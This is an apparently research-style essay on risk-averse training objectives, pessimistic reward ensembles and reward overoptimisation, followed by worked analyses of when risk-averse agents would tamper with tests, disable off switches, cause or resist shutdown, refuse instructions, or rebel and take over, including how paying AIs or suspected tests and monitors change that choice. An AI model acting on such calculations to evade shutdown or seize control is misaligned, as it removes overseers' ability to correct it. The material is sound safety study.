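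"Risk" can refer to variation over prompts, over the answers the model might sample, or over estimates of the reward. CVaR over prompts gives more weight to the lowest-scoring prompts, much as RiskPO concentrates on hard questions. CVaR over sampled answers penalises a model that occasionally writes a low-scoring answer.

In principle, though, neither of these changes which policy is best. A model that always writes the highest-scoring answer to each prompt has the best mean, CVaR and entropic risk, because no other policy can score higher on any prompt. If flattery scores 80 and the honest answer 70, all three objectives favour flattery. In practice the choice of objective still affects training, because a KL penalty and the model's limited abilities keep the model from always writing the top answer. But only caution over reward estimates corrects the scores themselves, for instance by lowering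 the score of flattery if some reward models detect it.

This argument applies to a model that writes a single answer. When a model browses the web, runs programs or talks to a user over several turns, the environment can respond unpredictably, so outcome risk matters again. Suppose a coding agent's honest solution passes the tests nine times in ten, while tampering with the tests always works. If the agent is cautious about outcomes and the reward depends only on passing, tampering looks like the safer choice.

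### Errors that every reward model shares

CVaR, like the effective reward, gives no protection against an exploit that no model flags. If all ten models gave the exploit 100, the agent would choose it wherever the designer applied CVaR. If all ten gave it 80, the agent that is cautious only about the models would pick Risky, which has a higher mean, but the one cautious about both uncertainties would switch from Steady to the exploit. Brown and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee safety, since it protects only against uncertainty that the agent's distribution over rewards represents.

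A shared error can be very small and still do great harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The AI's values are the same except that it assigns the collision 1. It can cause the collision with certainty, so caution about outcomes makes no difference. If ten reward models all had this error, caution across them would make no difference either. If one of the ten assigned the collision 0 instead, the collision's average value would be 0.9, equal to the best setting's, while its CVaR across the models at α = 0.1 would be 0.

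Cross and colleagues prove that when values run from 0 to 1 and people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can be enough for unlimited optimisation to produce the worst state. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so the AI could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still choose the collision. If people consider some states perfect, the AI has to be wrong about more states to produce the worst one, because it must also undervalue the perfect ones. The theorem shows that such errors are possible but does not establish how likely they are.

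Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an AI optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If it picked from the top tenth of the 1,024 settings, and only one of those caused a collision, the chance of a collision would be about 1%.

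## Whether pessimism holds up under strong optimisation

Limiting how hard a model optimises also limits what a developer gains from training it. A reward that stayed reliable however long training ran would be better. Researchers have tested whether pessimism provides such a reward by training language models well past the point where an ordinary proxy reward becomes unreliable. The results depend on who measures the true reward and when the experiment stops.

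### A reward model in place of people

Asking people to rate answers throughout training would be slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward. The language model never trained on that score, so it was an independent measure.

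They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed two simple curves:

best-of-N sampling: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem.

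The curve for reinforcement learning makes remedies hard to judge. It peaks when log d = a/b − 1, so if a/b is 2, the peak is at a d of about 2.7. A remedy that halves b moves the peak to a d of about 20, where the KL divergence is about 55 times as large. An experimenter who stopped at d = 10 would wrongly conclude that the remedy had eliminated overoptimisation, because the decline would not start until d reached about 20.

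Coste and colleagues used the same kind of gold model to test the pessimistic ensembles described earlier. They scored each answer by the ensemble's lowest reward or by its average reward minus a variance penalty. Both methods almost eliminated the fall in gold reward under best-of-N sampling. Under reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports less encouraging results. Reward models that agree on ordinary test answers can still disagree about the answers a language model learns to write. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But even members from different pretraining runs shared some errors, which the language models exploited.

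### Penalising what the reward model hasn't seen

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested such ensembles under harder conditions. They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 57,000 preference pairs, to relabel 30,000 pairs for proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against the proxies. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in their random seeds. Whether the ensemble used the lowest score or the variance penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward eventually fell.

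The proxies failed mainly on unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was very unlikely to appear at that point in the reward model's training data. Across three training runs, the proxy picked the better of two answers 72% to 76% of the time when the answers were supported, but only 58% to 62% of the time when they weren't (guessing would give 50%). The language model wrote more unsupported answers as training went on.

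Their own method, BSPO, applies pessimism to this problem. The reward model gets a second output that predicts the next token in its training data. If the language model generates a token with a predicted probability below one in 10,000, the training algorithm assigns it a value lower than any real answer could get. Other tokens keep their ordinary values. The penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can penalise an unfamiliar exploit that every model in an ensemble would score highly. The gold reward kept rising with proxies of all three sizes.

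The method also rules out good answers that look unlike the training data, and it can't correct the reward model's errors on familiar answers. Gold models are more consistent than people, so Dai and colleagues ran a further test with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training reward, as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model to the original.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
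|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The pessimistic ensemble avoided most of the decline but gained little. Its final win rate of 51.8% is hard to distinguish from a tie. An experiment would need about 6,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Two checkpoints also cannot show what would have happened with further training.

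### Answers that every model accepts

Developers can also build pessimism into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats

τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

as the reward for an answer y. Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and a larger τ keeps the two models closer together. DPO can overoptimise as well, because the reward it infers from a limited set of pairs contains errors.

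Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divide the preference pairs into separate subsets and train one model on each. Their method, PEPO, then bases each answer's probability on the lowest probability any model gives it.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 50% each to an honest answer and an exploit, while another assigns them 90% and 10%. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 50% and 10%, which become 83% and 17% when scaled to add up to 100%. Averaging the two models would leave the exploit at 30%. The full method also adjusts for differences in scale between the models. PEPO can sample from the combined distribution by drawing an answer from the first model and sometimes rejecting it. Here it keeps every honest answer and one in five exploits. If both models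 gave the exploit 50%, it would keep every exploit.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data covering a good policy's answers, but not those of every possible policy. The proof treats prompts and answers as finite lists of unrelated entries, and it requires many models. For 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 84 models, while the experiments used two or three.

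PEPO still did well in experiments. Barla and colleagues trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one with 34 billion, on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences between answers from various language models. They then measured each trained model's win rate against the original model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge. The judge is independent of the training objective, though it may have biases. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs, PEPO achieved win rates of 76.1% when training a Llama model and 87.2% when training a Mistral model, while the best rival designed to prevent overoptimisation achieved 70.7% and 82.8%.

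Two features of the comparison favour PEPO or make the results harder to interpret. Each ensemble member trains on only a half or a third of the data, so it makes fewer updates per epoch than DPO, and some of the levelling off may reflect less training. Also, a developer without a reliable judge wouldn't know which epoch was best. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss gave a worse model than stopping at the highest win rate.

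### Conservative training that may backfire

Staying close to a reference model is also often called conservative or pessimistic. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using τ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured true performance by the share of correct final answers, which is a good independent measure.

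To score the damage, they divided the proxy reward and the true reward each by the size of its starting value, then added up the gap between them over training whenever it was positive. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, and the most conservative model did worst, with 146.

The proposed mechanism is that a large τ makes the model's answers less varied, so the model enters the second stage with few ways to improve. Its answers also fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and training quickly finds the errors in that region.

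Most of the evidence for this account is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six, so three points can't reach that level. They report no repeated runs. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, was almost the same for all three models, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model's entropy rose slightly during the second stage. Its answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, although the paper concludes that conservative training pushes answers away from that data. The paper's proposition also states that a larger τ lowers entropy, while the proof derives the opposite.

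The ranking may even be an artefact of how damage was measured. For most of training, the gap was negative, meaning that true performance had grown more than the proxy reward relative to where each started. In the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a tiny constant, about 0.0000001. If the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of about 36% would give a gap of −3 million. Any later correct answer would then make the gap strongly negative, and negative gaps count as zero. The run with the smallest total could therefore have ranked best because its first batch happened to contain no correct answers.

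Finally, the penalty for drifting during the second stage also grew with τ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. Because the second stage maximised the average of the reward models' scores with no deduction for disagreement, the result doesn't bear on pessimistic rewards. It does raise the reasonable concern that a model can stay close to its reference model and still write answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, if the reward model was trained on other kinds of answers.

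### What CVaR training does to the worst answers

The methods so far guard against errors in the reward. Chaudhary and colleagues' *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method that guards against bad answers instead. For each prompt, it samples several answers, ranks them by reward, and trains on the lowest-scoring ones, so that the model maximises the CVaR of the reward over its own answers. The reward includes the usual KL penalty.

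Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, repeated this training at several values of α with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The three tasks were to answer potentially harmful requests safely, continue film reviews positively, and continue text without toxic language. The table compares the most and least cautious models. Higher scores are better throughout.

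| Task | Answers averaged | Before training | Trained at α = 0.9 | Trained at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Worst 20% | −2.83 | 5.57 | 8.48 |
| Harmful requests | Worst 80% | −2.38 | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Toxic language | Worst 20% | −0.460 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Toxic language | Worst 80% | −0.400 | −0.094 | −0.086 |

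Cautious training improved the worst fifth of answers in every task. The film reviews show the expected trade-off most clearly. Training at α = 0.9 raised the broader average but left the worst fifth less positive than before training, while training at α = 0.1 improved both more moderately. But these scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the film results are uncertain. In the other tasks, the cautious model did better even on the worst 80%, where a model trained at α = 0.9 should have had the advantage. Part of the difference probably comes from how well each training run went.

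Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose how cautious it should be. A small network predicts the threshold c in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and every sampled answer contributes to the update, as in return capping. They trained the model at five values of α, and at four values in between it scored almost as well as separate models trained for each. On the harmful requests at α = 0.2, for example, it scored 8.54 and the specialised model scored 8.58. The parts that respond to α added about 1% to the model's size.

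Almost all of these scores come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so they can't reveal an exploit of those models. They do show that CVaR training raises the lowest proxy rewards, as intended. Liu and colleagues also asked a separate language model, Gemma 4, to rate the answers for safety. Its ratings strongly favoured the adjustable model over the untrained one on harmful requests and put it about level with the specialised models. But all the trained models in that comparison used CVaR, so it doesn't show whether CVaR led to safer answers than training on the average reward would have.

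CVaR can also make errors in the reward more damaging. Suppose a reward model scores 1% of a model's answers 50 points too low. The average score falls by 0.5. If those answers are all among the worst 5%, CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by 10, because each counts 20 times as much. Much of the training then goes into removing answers that were acceptable.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, work out how this affects learning from comparisons when an adversary can reverse some of the labels. They bound the total regret, meaning the CVaR lost during learning compared with the best policy. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bound is proportional to

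√(K/α) + C/α,

where K is the number of comparisons and C the number of reversed labels. With K = 6,000, C = 20 and α = 0.2, the two terms are about 173 and 100. At α = 0.05 they are about 346 and 400. The part due to ordinary noise doubles, while the part due to just 20 wrong labels quadruples.

Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the current estimate is most uncertain, because a wrong label does the most damage there. In a simulated two-step problem at α = 0.2, with 20 reversed labels, this reduced regret across 6,000 episodes from about 5,400 to about 2,650. They calculated regret from the simulation's true reward. The experiment did not involve a language model, so we don't yet know how much label errors hurt CVaR training in practice.

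### Errors with heavy tails

A theorem can describe optimisation without limit, which no experiment can test. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem depends on a policy being able to exploit rare, enormous errors while incurring only a small KL penalty.

Let p be the probability that the reference model writes an answer whose score is at least t points too high. Suppose training raises the frequency of such answers to M/t. They then add about M points to the average score, and the KL divergence is at most

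(M/t) × log(1/p).

If the errors are heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The exploit also becomes rarer, so the true reward hardly changes. With light-tailed errors, log(1/p) grows at least in proportion to t, so the same gain always requires a KL divergence above some fixed positive amount.

A pessimistic ensemble increases the KL divergence needed to exploit reward-model errors, but it doesn't remove the problem. The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain 100 points. The probability p that an error exceeds t is 1/t² for heavy-tailed errors and exp(−t/10) for light-tailed errors. In the middle column, each answer gets the lowest score from four reward models with independent heavy-tailed errors, so the probability that all four errors exceed t is 1/t⁸.

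| Size of error, t | One model, heavy tail | Lowest of four, heavy tail | One model, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 5.20 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 10.0 |

For errors of the same size, the ensemble makes the exploit five to seven times as hard to reach, but an error six or seven times as large cancels the difference. The entropic effective reward is never below the lowest score, so it also fails when every model greatly overrates the exploit. Even the average minus a variance penalty fails in the limit, since a few answers will get enormous errors of nearly the same size from all four models, which keeps the penalty small. These results assume that the reward models err independently, which is the most favourable case for an ensemble. A single member whose errors are limited would help. If one model in ten scores an exploit at 50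 and the rest give it a million, its entropic effective reward at β = 0.05 is at most about 96.

A fixed cap on the reward works better. In the earlier example, the exploit is a one-in-a-million answer that scores a million. If ordinary answers score 50, raising the average score by 10 without a cap takes a KL divergence of less than 0.00002. With scores capped at 100, the model would have to use the exploit in a fifth of its answers to get the same gain, and the KL divergence would be about 2.3. A KL penalty of reasonable strength can prevent that.

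When α = 0.1, CVaR over the model's own answers doesn't rise until more than 90% of them use the exploit, because until then the worst tenth still score 50. Gradual training therefore doesn't push the model towards the exploit. But a model that always used it would have a CVaR of a million at a KL divergence of only 13.8, so an optimiser strong enough to find that policy would choose it unless the KL penalty was enormous. The model would then use the exploit in every answer, whereas a model maximising the average might have used it in one answer out of thousands.

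Another option is to apply the caution to the model's drift instead of its reward. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, does this by penalising risky deviations from the reference model. Its tests weigh performance against drift, but the method trains partly for low drift, so the drift results are not independent evidence about the true reward. A heavier penalty on large deviations also doesn't necessarily stop rare exploits. If the exploit's frequency rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, CVaR at α = 0.05 over the drift of whole answers is about 0.009. This is many times the ordinary KL divergence, but far smaller than the 99 points the exploit adds to the average score. A nested measure can give a larger penalty, because it reweights the drift at every token.

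Kwa and colleagues also measured existing reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed errors, so catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't explain the overoptimisation in current experiments. It could still arise with rewards from other sources, such as profits or the number of people who see a post, where a few values are vastly larger than the rest.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

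No experiment so far has trained pessimistic and ordinary models for long enough, with a trustworthy measure of the true reward, to show whether pessimism prevents over-optimisation or only delays it. A better experiment would start by planting an exploit, for instance by altering some of the training labels so that certain reward models in a ten-model ensemble learn to give high scores to a harmless but useless phrase. The experimenters would then know exactly which models score the phrase highly, and could vary the number from none to all ten.

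An experiment could train language models against the same ensemble and with the same KL penalty, varying only the objective: the plain average, a fixed cap, the entropic effective reward, the lowest score or CVaR over answers. Adding a version of BSPO would test whether penalising unfamiliar answers works better than relying on disagreement within the ensemble. The tasks should have answers that a program can check, and that program should not be used in training or to decide when to stop. People who don't know which method produced each answer could rate a sample, in case the models have found an exploit that nobody planted.

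If all ten reward models approve of the exploit, both supporters and sceptics of pessimism expect the ensemble methods to fail. They disagree about the runs in which one or two models reject it. If pessimism prevents overoptimisation, the true reward in those runs should level off and stay level. If the pessimistic score is just another proxy, the true reward should peak later than under the plain average, then fall while the pessimistic score keeps rising. Since halving b can move the peak 55 times as far in KL divergence, training would have to continue long after the pessimistic runs seemed stable. The experimenters would need to repeat each run with several random seeds. They would also need to report the true reward at the end of training as well as at its best, because a developer who has only the proxy can't tell when the best point has passed.

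## Whether risk aversion lowers or raises the incentive to take control

Developers can run experiments like that one, and correct what they find, only while they can still switch the agent off. Risk aversion gives an agent a reason not to seize control, because doing so is a gamble, but also a reason to prevent a shutdown, which would spoil its outcome.

### The off switch as bad luck

Suppose an agent gets a return of 100 if it completes its task, but with probability 0.05 its operators shut it down and it gets 0. It can disable the off switch at the start, but the effort reduces its return to 60. A risk-neutral agent leaves the switch alone, because its return then averages 95. An agent maximising CVaR at α = 0.05 disables the switch, because it considers only the worst 5% of episodes. Those all end in shutdown if it leaves the switch alone, for a return of 0, whereas disabling the switch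 guarantees 60. A CVaR agent does the same at any α below 0.125, and so does an entropic agent with β above about 0.047.

Now suppose disabling the switch fails with probability 0.1, and the agent then gets a return of 0. At α = 0.1, disabling the switch scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 50, so the agent leaves it alone. The table adds two cases in which control brings a much larger return.

| Result of disabling the switch | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Risk-neutral agent | CVaR agent |
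|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 60 | 60 | leaves it | disables it |
| 60 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 54 | 0 | leaves it | leaves it |
| 1,000 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 500 | 0 | disables it | leaves it |
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 1,000 | disables it | disables it |

Risk aversion changes the decision in only two of the four cases. It deters the agent from taking control when the attempt is unlikely to succeed but offers a large return, and leads the agent to take control when doing so is a safe way to get a smaller return. A risk-averse agent mainly chooses the option less likely to end badly. With a return of 60 from disabling the switch, a CVaR agent at α = 0.05 disables it if the attempt's chance of failure is below 5%, the same as the chance of a shutdown. For an entropic agent, the limit is 0.7% at β = 0.05 and 4.8% at β = 0.1, and it approaches 5% as β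 grows.

Operators can change the returns from both disabling the switch and leaving it alone. If a failed attempt returned −100 instead of 0, the CVaR agent at α = 0.05 would disable the switch only if the chance of failure were below about 1.9%. Alternatively, the operators could credit the agent with 60 whenever they shut it down. Leaving the switch alone would then never return less than disabling it, so no degree of risk aversion would favour disabling it. If they credited the agent with more than 100, however, it would try to get itself shut down.

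*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem by Thornley that covers both kinds of interference. The theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries, meaning sets of possible results with their probabilities. If the agent prefers a lottery it expects with the button unpressed to one it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the pressing. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the resulting lottery, not about having tampered with the button.

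The theorem doesn't require a risk-neutral agent. Risk aversion matters only by changing which lottery the agent prefers, and it can shift that preference towards shutdown or away from it. If a shutdown gave the agent a sure 50 and carrying on gave it the payoffs of Risky, a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 would press the shutdown button itself. In the switch example, carrying on is worth more than a shutdown, so every agent would disable the switch if doing so carried no penalty and were certain to work. The risk-neutral agent left the switch alone only because disabling it carried a penalty of 40.

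### The off switch as protection

So far the agent has known what its results are worth, so a shutdown could only reduce its reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that is unsure of its reward function. A human can press the off switch and the robot can disable it. A robot that treats its reward function as certain has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, because the human might press it by mistake. An unsure robot has a reason to keep the switch, because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

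Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 95% chance of being worth 100 and a 5% chance of being worth −1,000, and the human presses the switch only if the plan is bad. Leaving the switch averages 95 and never returns less than 0, while disabling it averages 45. A risk-neutral robot therefore leaves the switch. A risk-averse robot has a stronger reason to, since at α = 0.05 leaving the switch scores 0 and disabling it scores −1,000. The 5% chance of a shutdown, which was a danger in the first example, here protects the robot from the loss.

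This protection weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the chance of a bad plan is only 0.1%, and the human also stops one good plan in 20 by mistake. The risk-neutral robot now disables the switch, because its objective is 98.9 if it does and 94.9 if it leaves the switch on. The CVaR robot at α = 0.05 also disables it, for a value of 78 rather than 0. Shutdowns fill the worst 5% of episodes if it leaves the switch on, but disasters make up only 2% of the worst 5% if it disables it. An entropic robot with β = 0.05 leaves the switch on, for a value of 57 rather than −862, because it gives far more weight to the rare disaster. An agent that is cautious about its reward can therefore value human correction, but only if it still has doubts that the correction could resolve.

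### Seizing control to prevent a catastrophe

The proposal to pay AI systems for cooperating concerns the third row of the table, where rebellion is a gamble on an enormous prize. In Forethought's report, Thornley and MacAskill consider whether a risk-averse AI might rebel anyway to make a catastrophe less likely.

They imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. A dollar always buys one more blue paperclip or prevents one red one. The AI's utility is 1 − exp(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, so utility falls exponentially as p drops below zero. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, because 2,000 red ones have a utility of about −485 million and no number of blue ones has a utility above 1.

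Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips, and that a successful rebellion would prevent it. As before, the AI assigns a 50% chance to rebellion succeeding and a 51% chance to humans paying it $394 for cooperating. The catastrophe is independent of both.

| Result | If it rebels | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without payment | 10% | 9.8% |
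| Catastrophe with payment | 0% | 10.2% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% |

The AI cooperates even though cooperating doubles the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. With the payment, it can make 394 blue paperclips, which divides the catastrophe's weight in its expected utility by exp(3.94), or about 51. The 10.2% chance of a catastrophe with payment therefore counts about as much as a 0.2% chance of one without. Together with the 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without payment, this comes to slightly less than the 10% from rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill describe this as preferring a higher probability of mitigating catastrophes to a lower probability of preventing them completely.

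For a large catastrophe, the payment x has to satisfy, approximately,

x > (1/β) log( M / (C_rebel − C_coop) ),

where M is the chance of a catastrophe with payment, and C_rebel and C_coop are the chances of one without payment under each choice. Here this gives 100 × log(0.102/0.002), or about $393, the same as when there was no catastrophe to prevent. The 20% appears in all three probabilities and cancels out, so in this model it makes no difference how likely the catastrophe is.

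The cancellation depends on the AI being as likely to receive its payment in a catastrophe as at any other time. That is doubtful if the catastrophe is a war or a collapse that destroys the company that promised the payment. If the AI thought it had only a 30% chance of being paid in a catastrophe, cooperating would leave a 14% chance of a catastrophe without payment, compared with 10% for rebelling, and no sum would be enough to make it cooperate. Money must also be able to offset the harm. With paperclips of two colours it always can, but an AI might care about something that money couldn't make up for later, such as its own survival.

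### Refusing instructions that carry a risk

A risk-averse AI might disobey instructions even if it doesn't rebel. For example, one that wanted only to maximise human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill add that, in an extreme case, this AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse fates. Similarly, an AI that cared only about producing safety research could disobey any instruction that raised the chance that all such research would be destroyed.

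Payment helps here for the same reason as before. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe if the AI refuses, and kc the chance if it obeys. Refusing earns nothing. If the AI obeys, and has a probability s of receiving and spending its pay in a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe it can't mitigate is kc(1 − s). This is less than c when

k < 1/(1 − s).

If s is 50%, the AI tolerates a doubling of the risk, and if s is 90%, it tolerates a tenfold increase. But ordinary instructions could raise a very small risk by much larger factors. If an instruction raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could spend its pay in the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment doesn't fully solve this problem.

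They also recommend giving an AI a different kind of main goal, which is to follow instructions within certain constraints. The worst outcome by the AI's own standards is then a flagrant act of disobedience, and its safest option is to obey. This helps less if the AI's training has gone wrong, because it may not have the goal its developers chose.

### Seizing control for a steadier future

An AI can also regard the long-run future as a gamble. If it spends its wages making paperclips, its activity will slightly change where people are and when they meet. Over time, different people will be born, who will found different companies and buy different things. The number of paperclips in the distant future could therefore vary widely whether or not humans pay the AI. A successful takeover would remove much of this variation, because the AI would control production itself. This seems to give a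 risk-averse AI a reason to rebel.

Thornley and MacAskill calculate how strong a reason it is. They let Y be the unpredictable change in the number of paperclips, and add an independent copy of it to every result except a successful takeover. A takeover is worth 1,000 paperclips in this example. Writing M for the average of exp(−βY), which grows as Y becomes more variable, the AI cooperates if

0.49M + 0.51M exp(−βx) < 0.5M + 0.5 exp(−1,000β).

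The left side covers cooperation without and with payment, and the right side covers failed and successful rebellion. Without any variation, M is 1 and the AI needs a payment worth 392.95 paperclips. Dividing both sides by M shows that variation shrinks only the last term, which is already tiny. However large M becomes, the payment never has to exceed 393.18 paperclips. The difference of 0.23 between the two payments shrinks if a takeover brings more than 1,000 paperclips.

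Variation has so little effect because a failed rebellion also leaves the AI exposed to it, and a failed rebellion (50%) is slightly more likely than cooperation without payment (49%). The argument therefore requires the long-run uncertainty to be about equally bad after both outcomes. With probabilities this close, no payment would be enough if M were more than about 2% higher after unpaid cooperation than after a failed rebellion. With a 90% chance of payment and a 10% chance of successful rebellion, M could be almost nine times as high. So the reply is convincing for an AI that trusts its developers to pay and expects a rebellion to fail, but fragile for one that considers unpaid cooperation and a failed rebellion about equally likely.

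### Modest goals

Both replies rely on the ceiling on CARA utility, which makes a vast prize worth little more than a modest one. Long before this proposal, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that even an agent with a modest goal might gather resources without limit. His example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent, it has no better use for the resources.

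The argument also applies to capped objectives. A CVaR agent gains nothing from returns above its cap, but it always gains from becoming more certain of reaching the cap.

However, Bostrom's example requires that gathering resources has no relevant downside for the agent, and risk is a downside. Suppose the agent is 99.999% sure that it has its 32 paperclips. More checking can raise its chance of success by at most 0.001 percentage points. If seizing a factory to do the checking has a 1% chance of provoking humans into destroying the paperclips, it lowers the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, roughly a thousand times the most that checking could add. The agent would therefore expand only by means with less than a 0.001% chance of losing the paperclips. Bostrom expected such means to become available, because he thought advanced technology would make resources very easy to acquire.

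Time limits can also help. An agent that must make its paperclips by midnight gains nothing by checking them tomorrow, whereas one that must make them "as soon as possible" could keep checking forever. An agent with a yearly quota would risk next year's output if it provoked humans for the sake of this year's count.

### When success is almost certain

An agent that pursues a flawed objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whether or not it is cautious. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences before a very capable agent could maximise such an objective without causing a catastrophe, which they define as a result much worse than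 an untrained agent would produce by acting without any knowledge. For example, an untrained robot would fall over and do no harm, while a highly competent one with an arbitrary goal might make large, harmful changes to the world.

The amount of information needed is at least

(1/a) × D,

where D is large when pursuing an arbitrary goal competently would almost always end badly, and a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer can't just describe one safe outcome, because it may turn out to be unreachable. If a is one in a million, the designer needs something like a list of a million safe outcomes.

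Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers some forms of risk aversion, although they don't discuss it. Exponential utility applied to a fixed proxy reward is another fixed function of the outcome, and it contains no more information about what people want than the proxy did. CVaR doesn't fit the theorem directly, because its cap depends on which policies are available. But where nothing happens by chance, a CVaR agent picks the same policies as a risk-neutral one.

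In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its reward depends partly on how few outages there are. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Aversion to bad scores would not obviously stop the agent, because every protective shutdown makes the score worse, while a catastrophic blackout might count as a single outage.

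The theorem makes strong assumptions, including, in its basic form, that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but argue that the burden on the designer would remain enormous. They also assume that what people want is unrelated to which results the agent can bring about. A payment scheme is meant to break that assumption, since humans deliberately arrange for cooperation to bring a reward and for rebellion to be likely to fail. Marklund and colleagues instead suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or updating its objective as it acts. They prove that with the right limit on capabilities, even a proxy containing very little information can lead to better results than an untrained agent achieves.

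Risk aversion can greatly postpone the point at which capability becomes dangerous. Suppose an AI has the same offer of $394 with a 51% chance of payment, and a successful takeover would bring it a trillion dollars. A risk-neutral AI would rebel if its chance of success were above about one in five billion. A CARA agent with β = 0.01 would wait until its chance was about 50%. The gap between these thresholds covers the whole range in which an AI is capable enough to try but likely to fail.

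Beyond that range, whether the AI would accept payment instead of trying to take over depends on how much it trusts humans to pay. An AI with a 99% chance of taking over would accept about $529 if it were 99.5% sure of being paid, but would refuse any sum if it were only 98% sure. Developers can also lower the AI's confidence that a takeover would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill point out that any apparent opportunity to take over might be a test, and that monitors might be watching. If the AI thought one opportunity in ten was a test, it couldn't put its chance of success above 90%.

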